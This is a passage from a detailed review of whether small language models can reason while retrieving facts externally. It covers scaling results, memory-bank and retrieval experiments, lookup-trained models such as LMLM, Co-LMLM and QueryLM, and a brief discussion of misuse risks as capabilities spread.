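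For example, suppose a task consists of many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. A model that makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps. Someone who asks for one step at a time will barely notice the difference, but someone who wants the model to work alone for a whole day will find the more accurate one far more useful.

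Competition can also preserve the leaders' advantage. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so the gap between stronger and weaker chess programs no longer matters against people, but it still matters when the programs play each other. Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as fields where a slight lead over a rival can bring large rewards. They add that a company that leads early may keep its customers after others catch up, for instance by building its model into products that people already use.

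The access objection is therefore strongest for long or competitive tasks. A lasting gap in spending may hardly matter for tasks with a clear limit on how well they can be done, such as sorting email.

### Misuse as capabilities spread

Wider access also carries risks. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to be the first to encounter most dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems or helping to design biological weapons. The access effect then spreads those capabilities to more people. In the table above, the dangerous capabilities of today's $1 billion model would be available to someone with $3,600 after seven years.

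They see the time in between as a chance to prepare. Developers could test their models for dangerous capabilities, warn governments, and use their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. This may not work in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped design. They suggest controlling other things an attacker would need in that case, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

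Releasing a model's weights shortens this preparation time. A company can add safeguards to a model it hosts or withdraw the model, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Pilz and colleagues would therefore limit access to the weights of advanced models to responsible researchers. That conflicts with the case for local models, which appeal to people partly because no company can monitor their use or switch them off.

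How much danger this adds depends on the kind of harm. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms require only a certain level of ability, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Small models may eventually reach that level. Other harms depend on how many targets an attacker can reach, or how quickly, and a larger budget still makes a difference for those.

### Dependence on larger models and search indexes

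Developers of small models may also remain dependent on developers of large ones. Karpathy told Patel that almost every small model is "almost certainly distilled". He had earlier described how each model helps to produce the training text for the next. If he is right, cheap small models are partly a by-product of expensive large ones. Small-model developers would have trouble keeping up if the leading companies stopped releasing weights and refused to let others train on their models' outputs.

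Retrieval creates a similar dependence on whoever owns the search index, because a phone can hold an encyclopedia but not an index of the whole web. A model that stores fewer facts takes less compute to run but has to look up more, which makes its owner more dependent on a search provider that can raise its prices, change its rankings or refuse service.

Proponents can reply that dependence is a matter of degree. Nobody can take back an open-weight teacher model once others have downloaded it, and a local datastore may cover most of what a clinic or a school needs. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that having more developers would bring in more perspectives, reduce systematic bias and encourage competition. That could happen even if they all started from a few large models, though the models they built would probably inherit some of the same gaps and biases.

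### The questions in dispute

Supporters of the proposal, people who think capable models must be large and people who doubt that access will widen disagree about the following factual questions:

1. How many facts must a model store in order to reason well? Karpathy expects a basic curriculum to be enough, while Goedecke suspects that reasoning depends on far more.
2. Do broad concepts fit in a few billion parameters if the training text is good enough?
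3. Can a small model tell when it needs to search, and find an idea that it has never met?
4. Can it make good use of what it finds, particularly in a long document?
5. For which tasks do people stop wanting a stronger model, and is a local one then cheap and fast enough for them to choose it?
6. Does the gap between small and large training budgets close on the tasks people care about, and how long does it take?
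7. Could developers keep improving small models without new large models to learn from, and could users do without other companies' search indexes?

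## Which knowledge a model must hold in its weights

Suppose someone asks a model on their phone how old the engineer of a local bridge was when it opened. The model needs knowledge of language to understand the question, common knowledge that bridges have opening dates and engineers have birth dates, and a procedure for subtracting the birth year from the opening year. The two years are long-tail facts unless the bridge is famous. The model also needs to know what sources it could look up, such as a local history that might contain them.

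Retrieval would move long-tail facts out of the weights and leave everything else in. This would save a lot of space only if those facts take up most of the space in the weights, and it would work only if a model can learn to reason without storing them.

### Language and common knowledge

*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) measured which abilities depend on model size. It scored 23 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, on language, reading and recall. The language score covered grammar, word meanings and whether one sentence follows from another. The reading score mostly covered questions that came with a passage. The recall score covered trivia and common misconceptions, which the models had to answer without a text to consult.

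All three scores rose with size. On the fitted lines, a model with ten times as many parameters scores about 14 percentage points higher on recall but only about 7 points higher on language. Size explained 81% of the variation in recall and about half of the variation in language, so a developer's training choices seem to matter more for language. One Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 69% on language, nearly as high as an OLMo model with 32 billion (71%).

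Grammar takes up especially little room in a model's weights. When the models had to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, the smallest scored 79% and the largest 83%. Scores on tests of sentence meaning rose much more, from 41% to 81%. But those tests also require some reasoning, because the model has to judge whether one statement implies another.

The reading score stopped improving at about 9 billion parameters, which Collado-Montañez and colleagues take as a sign that modest models can work well with facts from outside their weights. One of the five reading tests looks unreliable, because the smallest model scored 56% on it and the largest only 14%. Without that test, the average is 59% for the smallest model, 70% to 72% for two models with just over a billion parameters, 83% for a Qwen model with 7 billion and 84% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Scores for reading short passages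 therefore seem to level off at around 7 billion parameters rather than 1 billion.

The evidence is limited because the models came from different developers who used different training text, and all the tests were mainly in English. When the researchers grouped the models into small, medium and large, the medium and large groups did not differ statistically significantly on any of the three scores, including recall. They also point out that metaphors and cultural references depend on both language and world knowledge, so no test can completely separate the two.

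### Rare facts and model size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested recall alone, over a much wider range of model sizes. The test has 1,400 questions (1,311 after Li removed ambiguous ones) whose answers a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year a museum opened or a computer scientist's field of research. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity and put them to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

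Each tenfold increase in model size added about 16 percentage points to the score. On the fitted line, a model with 1 billion parameters answers about 24% of the questions, one with 10 billion answers 40%, and one with a trillion answers 72%. A tenfold increase adds only 7 points on the easiest level, because those facts already fit in very small models, compared with 30 points on the fourth level. On the hardest level the median score is about 8%, and the best models reach only about 22% to 28%, partly through lucky guesses. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters cannot reliably name a researcher's field and one of their works if their papers have 10 to 50 citations.

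Part of this growth comes from how Li selected the questions, which favours large models. Li assigned questions to levels by checking which of six increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped the roughly 15% that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. But scores on SimpleQA, a factual test built by other researchers, track model size almost as closely across the ten models with published scores.

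Li also asked whether newer models store more facts per parameter. On many benchmarks, newer models outperform older ones of the same size. By one estimate, the "Densing Law", capability per parameter doubles every three and a half months. If factual knowledge grew at that rate, models of a fixed size would have gained about 1.3 points a month on Li's test. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the actual gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

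The uncertainty range includes a small improvement. At the top of Li's range, a new model would match a year-old model about 1.8 times its size. Under the Densing Law, it would match one about 11 times its size.

Over a similar period, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning and factual recall are partly separate, because reasoning improved quickly while factual recall barely changed. However, it does not show that a model can do without its facts, because the models that got better at reasoning still knew about as many facts as older models of the same size.

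Letting models think before answering made little difference to recall. Scores improved in 18 of 30 pairs of models, with an average gain of 2.3 points across all 30, and the benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions. The limit also applies to mixture-of-experts models. Their total number of parameters predicted their factual recall better than the number used for each token.

### Keeping facts in parameters but out of fast memory

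A model could also keep its facts in parameters and load only the ones it needs. Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, built such a system at Apple. They divided 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by topic, then split each group into 16 smaller ones, repeating this until they had four levels, with 65,536 groups at the lowest. They gave each group at the levels they chose to use its own block of parameters. Together, the blocks form a memory bank alongside a small ordinary model.

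During training, each document updates the small model and only the blocks for its own groups, so a page about football does not change the parameters that store chemistry. To answer a question, the system compares the question with the centres of the 16 largest groups and picks the closest. It then repeats this with the 16 groups inside that one and continues down through the levels, making at most 64 comparisons in total. The system adds the chosen blocks to the small model, which then writes the answer.

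The smallest version had 160 million parameters and fetched 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion. On seven tests that call for more specific knowledge, its average score rose from 34.1% to 40.3%, about the same as an ordinary model with 410 million parameters (40.9%). Some of the gain came from extra training. To measure how much, the researchers trained a generic block of the same size and used it for every question.

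| Small model | Common knowledge, generic block | Common knowledge, fetched blocks | Specific knowledge, generic block | Specific knowledge, fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 47.9% | 48.7% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 55.5% | 56.1% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 64.4% | 64.5% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

Fetching the right block added about four points on specific knowledge and less than one on common knowledge. This suggests that the small model had learned the common knowledge itself but relied on the bank for many of the rarer facts.

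The effect was much larger for atomic numbers. For the fifth of chemical elements that appear least often in the training text, the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the right atomic number 17% of the time, and the version with a memory bank did so 83% of the time. When the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the bank in the 410-million-parameter version, its accuracy across the elements fell from 70% to 20%, so the facts were stored in the blocked part.

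Pouransari and colleagues attribute the 17% to forgetting, in which training on unrelated text keeps overwriting facts that appear only occasionally. Lack of space cannot explain it, since the whole periodic table takes up almost no room. Llama 3.2, an open-weight model with about a billion parameters, got 96.6% of the atomic numbers right with no memory bank. A small model may therefore fail to learn a rare fact even when it has room for it.

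This design saves fast working memory, which is scarcer than storage on a phone. The facts still take up storage, and a bank of 4.6 billion parameters is 29 times the size of the model it serves. A mixture-of-experts model may need different sub-networks for every token, so a device normally keeps all of them in fast memory. Apple's system chooses its blocks once for each question, and the rest can stay in slower storage. Because the few broad blocks are useful for many questions, the device can keep them in faster memory and leave the many narrow ones on a disk. For one hypothetical device, the researchers calculated that loading the blocks this way would take 38 milliseconds, compared with 198 if everything came from an external disk.

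They also compared the memory bank with ordinary retrieval. The 1.4-billion-parameter model alone scored 46.9% on specific knowledge. Retrieving passages from Wikipedia raised this to 49.2%, and the memory bank raised it to 52.4%. The bank took up 42 gigabytes, twice as much as the Wikipedia datastore, but needed less computation per question because the model did not have to read any passages. The comparison is a little unfair to retrieval, since the search system was basic and the models had not been trained to use its results. In the one model where the researchers tried combining the two methods, the combination worked better than either alone.

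### How far retrieval can replace training

In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a developer should split a fixed amount of text between training data and a datastore. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and gave them datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from the same source. They tested the models on nine sets of questions about science, common sense and general knowledge. For each question, a search system put the five best-matching passages in the model's context window.

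They then fitted a formula for the loss, which is higher when a model gives the right answer a lower probability:

*L* = *P* − *C* × (*N* / 1 billion)^(−δ) × (*D* / 10*N*)^(−ζ) × log(1 + η × *R* / 1 billion)

*P* = *A* × (*N* / 1 billion)^(−α) + *B* × (*D* / 1 billion)^(−β) + *L*₀

- *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *R* is the number of tokens in the datastore.
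- *P* is the loss without retrieval. It falls as the model and its training text grow, with α and β setting how quickly, but never below the floor *L*₀. *A* and *B* set how much of the loss comes from having too small a model or too little text.
- Everything after the minus sign is the benefit of retrieval. *C* sets its overall size for a given test.
- The term with δ adjusts for the size of the model. A positive δ means that smaller models benefit more. On Natural Questions δ is about 0.6, so a model with 3 billion parameters gets about half the benefit of one with 1 billion, if both have the same amount of training text per parameter.
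- The term with ζ adjusts for training tokens per parameter, with 10 as the reference point. A positive ζ means that lightly trained models benefit more. On Natural Questions ζ is about 0.26, so training on ten times as much text cuts the benefit to about 55%.
- The logarithm means that each addition to the datastore helps less than the one before. The constant η sets how soon retrieval starts to help, but the experiments could not pin it down, because even the smallest datastores already gave most of the benefit. At the value the researchers used, going from 1 billion to 20 billion tokens increases the benefit by only about a fifth.

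The formula had an average error of 6.3% when predicting the loss of models that were not used to fit it. Both δ and ζ were positive on seven of the nine tests. The exceptions were CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which rely on common sense and multi-step reasoning.

A datastore with one token for each of the model's parameters gave a median of 91% of the largest benefit from retrieval. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that is 3 billion tokens, or about 12 gigabytes of text, which fits easily on a laptop. This result probably makes retrieving rare facts look easier than it is. The datastores were random samples of the web, so most rare facts were probably missing from even the large ones. On the two tests with open-ended factual questions, the share of exactly right answers hardly changed. Someone who needs particular facts still has to store the documents that contain them.

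Retrieval also helped when the datastore contained only text that the model had already seen in training. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, the benefit was 72% to 92% as large as with unseen text. These models had evidently not retained everything useful in their training text.

But retrieval could not efficiently replace training until the model had trained on about five tokens per parameter. A model with a billion parameters would reach that point after 5 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards. The finding fits Karpathy's idea of a basic curriculum, although it does not show what the curriculum should contain.

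### Why small models gain likelihood and larger ones gain accuracy

The formula concerns the probability that a model gives to the right answer. When Singh and colleagues instead measured accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests, the pattern reversed, and larger, more heavily trained models gained more.

Both can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a small model assigns a 1% probability to the right answer and 4% to a plausible wrong one. Retrieving a relevant passage raises these to 5% and 10%, so the right answer becomes five times as likely, but the model still chooses the wrong one. A larger model starts at 20% for the right answer and 25% for the wrong one, and the same passage moves them to 35% and 20%. The right answer becomes only 1.75 times as likely, but the model now chooses it.

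The researchers traced the reversal to the step where the right answer is compared with wrong ones. A passage on the right topic probably makes every related answer more plausible, so a model has to understand the passage to choose between them. Accuracy matters more here because people who use a model care about the answer it gives. The smallest models seem unable to make full use of the relevant text that search supplies.

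The retriever also used a network with 8 billion parameters to match questions to passages, making it larger than any of the models it served. A phone would need enough memory for that network or would have to use a weaker retriever.

### Procedures and skills

Goedecke suspects that models learn to reason from concrete examples and cannot keep the skill without them. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) investigated which training documents a model draws on. The study used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and estimated how each of 5 million training documents had affected their answers to 80 questions. Half of the questions were factual and half were simple maths problems.

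The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. They almost never included the answer to a maths problem, but tended to show how to do that type of problem, often in computer code. A document that helped with one problem about the slope of a line usually helped with others.

Goedecke is therefore probably right that examples matter, but these were examples of methods rather than miscellaneous facts. That favours selecting training text carefully. The result is narrow, though, because the problems involved two-step arithmetic, slopes and simple equations, and the researchers chose types that the models already got right at least 80% of the time.

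In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) worked more directly, deleting memorised material from a finished model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. They looked for components of the weights that matter to only a few texts. Disturbing a component that the model uses for many texts makes its predictions worse on average across the training data, but disturbing one that helps it recite a single passage hardly changes that average. They removed the components with the least average effect from three of the model's later layers.

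| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The model lost the most accuracy on rare facts. Its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while its accuracy on very common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Its logic and reading abilities, which the proposal depends on, barely declined.

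The edit damaged the model's arithmetic. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and correctly found that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. A calculator would fix this failure, but it is harder to know which other skills share components with memorised facts. The edited model also became somewhat worse at predicting text in general.

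The experiment also leaves open whether the model needed the facts to learn to reason. OLMo-2 learned both together, and Merullo and colleagues removed the facts afterwards. Removing them also did not reduce the size of the model that had to be trained.

### Learning to reason with fewer facts

Other researchers have tried leaving facts out from the start. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models pretrained on text that lacked cues about particular people, places and other named things. When the necessary facts were in the context window, these models answered questions more accurately than ordinary ones. Not knowing facts in advance therefore need not make a model worse at reading them, although the tests covered reading and fact-checking rather than difficult reasoning.

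*HRM-Text* (2026) reports strong results on two sets of maths problems from a compact model trained on only 40 billion unique tokens, a small fraction of the usual amount. Only part of that text was meant to teach facts. The model did worse on broad knowledge, which fits the idea of a reasoning core, but nobody has yet tested it with a datastore.

It is also a recurrent model, which means it runs the same layers repeatedly. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) tested this reuse in controlled experiments and found that it improved reasoning considerably but barely changed how much knowledge the model could store. This makes sense if facts need storage and reasoning needs steps of computation. A small model could then reason better without more parameters, though it would need more computation for every token.

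Some facts do seem necessary for learning to reason. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) used a task that requires following a chain of steps. Every step appeared in the training data as an isolated fact, but only some appeared in worked examples. A mixture of the two could beat either alone, and longer chains could require a larger share of isolated facts. A ten-step chain fails if the model is missing any one step, and looking up each step separately would be slow. However, the reasoning used these facts, so the result does not support memorising trivia.

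Learning facts and learning language can also interfere with each other during training. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny models on artificial sequences that combined 100 invented facts with 10 patterns standing in for language. When either part was made more complicated, the models learned both more slowly. When each fact appeared in only one or two patterns, some models could not recall it in a new pattern, and some got the pattern itself wrong. Developers who want a model to hold a basic set of facts would probably have to present each one in many different ways.

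Reasoning may need a minimum number of parameters even if it needs few facts. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that larger models improved more in knowledge than in reasoning, and that most of the improvement in reasoning came between about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The main reason was that the smallest models "overthought", and further thinking made their results worse. Beyond 8 billion, reasoning improved little with size. These results suggest that 8 billion parameters is a promising size for a laptop model, and they make it less likely that 1 billion will be enough soon.

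### Knowing what exists to look up

A model that has heard of something can search for the details. In Li's results, for things with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding or opening years. For the most obscure things, the figures were 30% and 26%. Models therefore often know a famous thing's name without its date, as Karpathy wants from a cognitive core, but they usually know neither for an obscure thing.

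Models often guessed the missing date even when they had the name. They gave a wrong year for 37% to 47% of the questions about years, although they could have answered "I don't know". On questions about capital cities, wrong answers were below 1%. A wrong year is hard to spot because any four-digit number looks plausible.

The earlier calculation for rare diseases showed that storing the names of more things would take little space. Apple's ordinary model had trouble with atomic numbers, which suggests that learning the names is harder than storing them. If a disease appears in only a few documents, a small model may forget it during training, and its developers would have to deliberately repeat it in the training data.

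Singh and colleagues estimated the value of knowing what to search for by adding the correct answer to each query. Accuracy improved modestly on tests of rare facts and common sense, with larger gains for larger models. It barely changed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Ordinary queries for those problems retrieved mostly worksheets, forum posts and product listings, which did not help a model work out what to calculate.

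Larger models that can search the web also rely on what they already know. *LiveBrowseComp* gave 11 models the same search tools and questions designed so that stored knowledge would be little help. The models scored lower than on older tests, and their ranking changed. The change in ranking suggests that some models had succeeded on the older tests partly from memory. The lower scores alone would not show this, because the new questions may simply have been harder.

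Apple's memory bank might avoid part of this problem, because the system picks blocks based on the wording of the question and the model does not have to write a query. If the system picked a block with information about porphyria based on a patient's notes, the model might suggest the disease even though its own weights contained nothing about it. But the system might just as easily pick a block about appendicitis, and the researchers did not test anything like this.

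### What experiments on small models cannot show

The experiments that varied retrieval and memory most carefully used models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Training dozens of larger ones would cost far more. Models of this size are enough to study recall and simple questions, but the experiments provide very little evidence about whether a small model could do difficult reasoning without facts stored in its weights.

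The main problem is that the models could not do difficult reasoning. If a researcher trained two such models, one with facts and one without, and both failed nearly every problem in a university maths exam, their equal scores would not show that facts are unnecessary. If stored facts matter only for the kind of reasoning that larger or better-trained models can do, experiments at this scale would not reveal their importance. Apple's researchers explicitly left improvements in reasoning to future work.

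The models also had unusually little training. The scaling study's 3-billion-parameter model was trained on at most 75 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter. The recent small models surveyed by Lu and colleagues were typically trained on more than 1.5 trillion tokens, which would be over 500 per parameter for a model of the same size. If the formula still held at 500 tokens per parameter, retrieval would raise the likelihood of the right answer on Natural Questions by less than half as much, though accuracy might improve more.

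These models also did not go through the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach reasoning. That training could make stored facts less important, by teaching a model to check its work and search when it gets stuck, or more important, because a model has to come up with a promising approach before training can reward it. A convincing test would pretrain two models of about 8 billion parameters, with most long-tail facts removed from the text used for one, give both the same reinforcement learning and search tools, and compare them on problems that at least one of them can solve.

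## Training small models to look facts up

In most of the experiments described so far, a search system supplied passages to a model trained on ordinary text. Part of that training went into memorising facts the model could have looked up. Developers can instead teach a model during pretraining to look up a fact when it would otherwise have to recall it. LMLM, the earliest of the three systems described here, does this by querying a database of simple facts. Co-LMLM searches a larger collection without writing out a query, and QueryLM writes web searches.

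### Leaving the answer out of the loss

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built LMLM around facts that consist of an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Dante Alighieri, birth date, 1265". They took about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and inserted a lookup just before each fact of this kind. The original words stay in place after the lookup, so "Dante Alighieri was born in 1265" becomes a longer sequence:

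| Piece of training text | Who supplies it when the model runs | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| "Dante Alighieri was born in" | The model | Yes |
| A marker that opens a lookup | The model | Yes |
| "Dante Alighieri", "birth date" | The model, as its query | Yes |
| "1265", as the result of the lookup | The database | No |
| "1265", as the next word of the sentence | The model, which can copy it | Yes |

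An ordinary model's loss counts every token, but LMLM's skips the values that come from the database. Crespin and colleagues, who use the same method in KARLA, write this masked loss as

*L* = −Σ *mₜ* × log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ₋₁*)

Here *xₜ* is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to it given the earlier tokens. The mask *mₜ* is 0 for tokens that the database returned and 1 for all others.

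Suppose an ordinary model gives "1265" a probability of one in a thousand. That token adds 6.9 to its loss, and the model can reduce this only by memorising the year. In LMLM's version of the sentence, the year returned by the lookup adds nothing to the loss. The second "1265" does count, but the model can copy it from the lookup result. If it does so with a probability of 90%, that token adds only 0.1 to the loss, so memorising Dante's birth year would gain almost nothing. The query still counts in full, so the model learns that people have birth dates and how to look them up.

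When the trained model writes a query, the system pauses it and looks for the closest entry in a database of 54.6 million facts. The system compares meanings, so a query for "date of birth" can find an entry under "birth date", and it rejects matches that are too weak. It then adds the value from the matching entry to the context window, and the model continues writing.

Zhao and colleagues compared LMLM, a model with 382 million parameters that looks facts up in a database, with an otherwise identical model that learned from the same text without lookups. They had both models write short biographies and measured the share of claims that a reference source supported. LMLM scored 31.9% and the ordinary model 14.0%. Llama 2, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters and no database, scored 34.0%.

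The advantage over ordinary retrieval was less consistent. At 355 million parameters, LMLM scored 23.9% on biographies, while a model that read four Wikipedia articles before answering scored 20.1%. On T-REx, a test in which models complete a statement with a missing fact, LMLM scored 58.7% and the model that read articles scored 75.8%. The second model appears to be OpenAI's original GPT-2, because its scores without articles match GPT-2's. The comparison is only approximate because GPT-2 was not trained on the same text as LMLM.

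When the database was switched off, the 382-million-parameter LMLM's T-REx score fell from 58.1% to 38.5%, well below the ordinary model's 52.0%, so the mask had reduced how much LMLM memorised. LMLM had still memorised some facts, because the mask covers only those that someone marked. If another sentence in the training text gives Dante's birth year without a lookup, the model is still trained to remember the year.

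LMLM's format is also restrictive. It suits birth dates and capital cities, but the reason for Dante's exile from Florence doesn't fit neatly into an entity, a relation and a value.

### Searching without writing a query

An overlapping team at Cornell released Co-LMLM in July 2026. In this system, a fact can be any short stretch of text. Feldman and colleagues marked about 240 million facts in Wikipedia and raised the total to 2.2 billion by adding educational web pages. The earlier estimate of how much room facts take up used the same two collections of text.

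In the Dante sentence, the markup puts an opening marker before the year and a closing marker after the value that the search should return. As in LMLM, the loss excludes the value. The value often paraphrases the original words, such as "May 21, 1925" for "21 May 1925", so that the model learns to reword what it retrieves.

The markup also pairs each fact with a question, in this case "When was Dante Alighieri born?". The model never has to write this question. It turns the text up to the opening marker into a vector, and separately turns the question into another vector. Training pulls the two vectors together and pushes each away from the vectors of unrelated facts. This is a contrastive objective, and for a batch of *B* facts it is

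*L*₂ = −(1/2*B*) Σᵢ [ log( exp(*fᵢ*·*qᵢ*/τ) / Σₖ exp(*fᵢ*·*qₖ*/τ) ) + log( exp(*qᵢ*·*fᵢ*/τ) / Σₖ exp(*qᵢ*·*fₖ*/τ) ) ]

- *fᵢ* is the vector at the opening marker of fact *i*, and *qᵢ* is the vector of its question.
- *fᵢ*·*qᵢ* measures how similar they are, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- The first fraction is the probability of picking the right question for a fact from all the questions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right fact for a question.
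- τ, which the researchers set to 0.07, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. If Dante's sentence has a similarity of 0.8 to its own question and 0.5 to two others, the first fraction is about 97%.

The total loss is the masked loss plus a quarter of *L*₂. After training, the researchers ran the model over the whole collection and stored the vector at every opening marker, together with the fact that followed. Two documents may give Dante's birth year in very different words, but training has pulled both vectors towards nearly the same question, so they should end up close together.

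To use the index, the model writes an opening marker whenever it is about to state a fact. The system takes the vector at that position, finds the most similar stored vector and inserts the fact linked to it. This takes the model about 2 milliseconds, not counting the search. A version that wrote out its questions took about 29 milliseconds and was much less accurate.

### Co-LMLM against models that can also search

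Feldman and colleagues report that a model with 360 million parameters predicted the text of web pages it had not seen in training better than SmolLM2, an open-weight model of the same size trained on about 40 times as much text. They also report that it scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, which is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5.

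In both cases Co-LMLM could search an index and the other models could not. SimpleQA Verified is meant to measure what a model can recall from its weights, so the leaderboard scores of the larger models say little about how they would do with a search engine. The fairer comparison gives other small models four Wikipedia passages for each question:

| Model with 360 million parameters | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA (rare things) | TriviaQA | T-REx |
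|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, no search | 1.4% | 22.7% | 25.4% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2 with passages | 17.9% | 36.9% | 52.2% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same text, with passages | 15.3% | 33.9% | 42.5% | 86.4% |
| Co-LMLM | 21.7% | 50.6% | 36.9% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM with passages as well | 27.8% | 51.8% | 48.8% | 86.5% |

Most of Co-LMLM's 20-point lead on SimpleQA Verified comes from having something to search, because the lead shrinks to about 6 points when the ordinary model is given passages. Compared with that model, Co-LMLM does much better on rare things but worse on trivia and on completing statements. A passage contains many facts and the words around them, which probably helps when a question doesn't match a single marked fact.

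On five tests of language understanding and common sense, Co-LMLM averaged 55.1%, almost the same as the ordinary model trained on the same text (55.0%). SmolLM2, which was trained on 40 times more text, averaged 61.4%. The lookups therefore did not harm general abilities, but they did not replace what SmolLM2 had learned from its extra training.

Co-LMLM also provides some direct evidence on whether a small model searches when it needs to. The model often did not, and forcing a lookup before every answer raised its score on SimpleQA Verified from 21.7% to 27.6%. On PopQA, forced lookups corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct ones wrong. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, the model got 45 wrong. In 32 of these it had searched and found the wrong fact, in 12 it had not searched for the relevant fact, and in one it had misused a correct result.

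Some of the bad searches would also have failed with a larger model. For example, at least five books are called *Rage*, and a question about the author of one retrieved the author of another.

### Pretraining on web searches

LMLM and Co-LMLM can use only collections that someone has already marked up. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) trained QueryLM to write ordinary search queries, so its owner can switch search engines without preparing the text first.

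Their markup can place a search before a missing value, as LMLM does with Dante's birth year, but also right after Dante's name, or before "La Commedia" in a sentence about the original title of his masterwork. In that last case, a useful query depends on words much earlier in the sentence. An annotating model estimates how likely a search is to be useful at each point in a document, and writes a query wherever the probability is at least 5%. A keyword search over 134 million web documents then returns a few sentences. The researchers keep the search only if those sentences share enough words with what comes next in the original document.

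QueryLM uses the same masked loss, computed on the document and the queries but not on the search results. Unlike LMLM's database, the search engine may return text that lacks the answer, and training on such results helps. A version trained on results guaranteed to contain the answer relied on them more heavily but did worse with a real search engine.

Ponkshe and colleagues trained QueryLM models with 400 million, 1.4 billion and 3.3 billion parameters on educational web pages. For each one, they also trained an ordinary model of the same size with the same amount of computation. QueryLM used part of its computation on queries and results, so it was trained on less original text. At 1.4 billion parameters, it was trained on 28 billion tokens of documents, compared with 44 billion for the ordinary model.

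They then tested both on eight sets of questions, using Tavily, a commercial web search service. Questions in four of the sets need a single fact, and those in the other four need two facts combined. The first pair of columns below shows the share of answers that contained the right words, and the other pairs show the share that a larger model judged correct. Scores are therefore comparable only within a pair of columns.

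| Size | Before fine-tuning: ordinary | QueryLM | After general fine-tuning: ordinary | QueryLM | After search-heavy fine-tuning: ordinary | QueryLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.5% | 24.8% | 16.5% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 26.2% |
| 1.4 billion | 18.6% | 30.3% | 20.4% | 27.8% | 33.1% | 36.0% |
| 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 33.7% | 36.9% | 39.4% |

*Search From the Start* emphasises that the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM beats or matches the ordinary 3.3-billion-parameter model. Before fine-tuning, QueryLM scores 30.3% and the ordinary model 23.9%. After fine-tuning, the two are about level. The ordinary model, which the paper describes as matched in computation, is matched to the larger QueryLM. It took about five times as much computation to train as the 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM, which makes the smaller model's result more impressive.

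QueryLM's large lead before fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the ordinary models had never been trained on text with search results in the middle. When the researchers moved the retrieved evidence to the start of the text in a separate test, the ordinary models made as much use of correct evidence as QueryLM did. Part of the lead therefore comes from QueryLM's training on that format.

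A small amount of search-heavy fine-tuning removes most of QueryLM's remaining lead. The researchers used about 53,000 conversations, roughly a fifth of which they had chosen for adding searches. The conversations totaled 35 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what the 1.4-billion-parameter models processed in pretraining. After this fine-tuning, the ordinary models were 2.5 to 3.8 points behind QueryLM. The lead was larger after general fine-tuning, which is closer to what developers usually do. A developer who cares about search could probably get most of the benefit from search-heavy fine-tuning, without marking up the pretraining text.

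In one of the paper's comparisons, the 400-million-parameter QueryLM could search, while SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that took about 6,700 times as much computation to train, could not. QueryLM averaged 24.8% and SmolLM3 23.6%. But SmolLM3 scored higher on all four sets that require combining facts, although some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Search made up for the small model's missing facts better than for its weaker ability to combine them.

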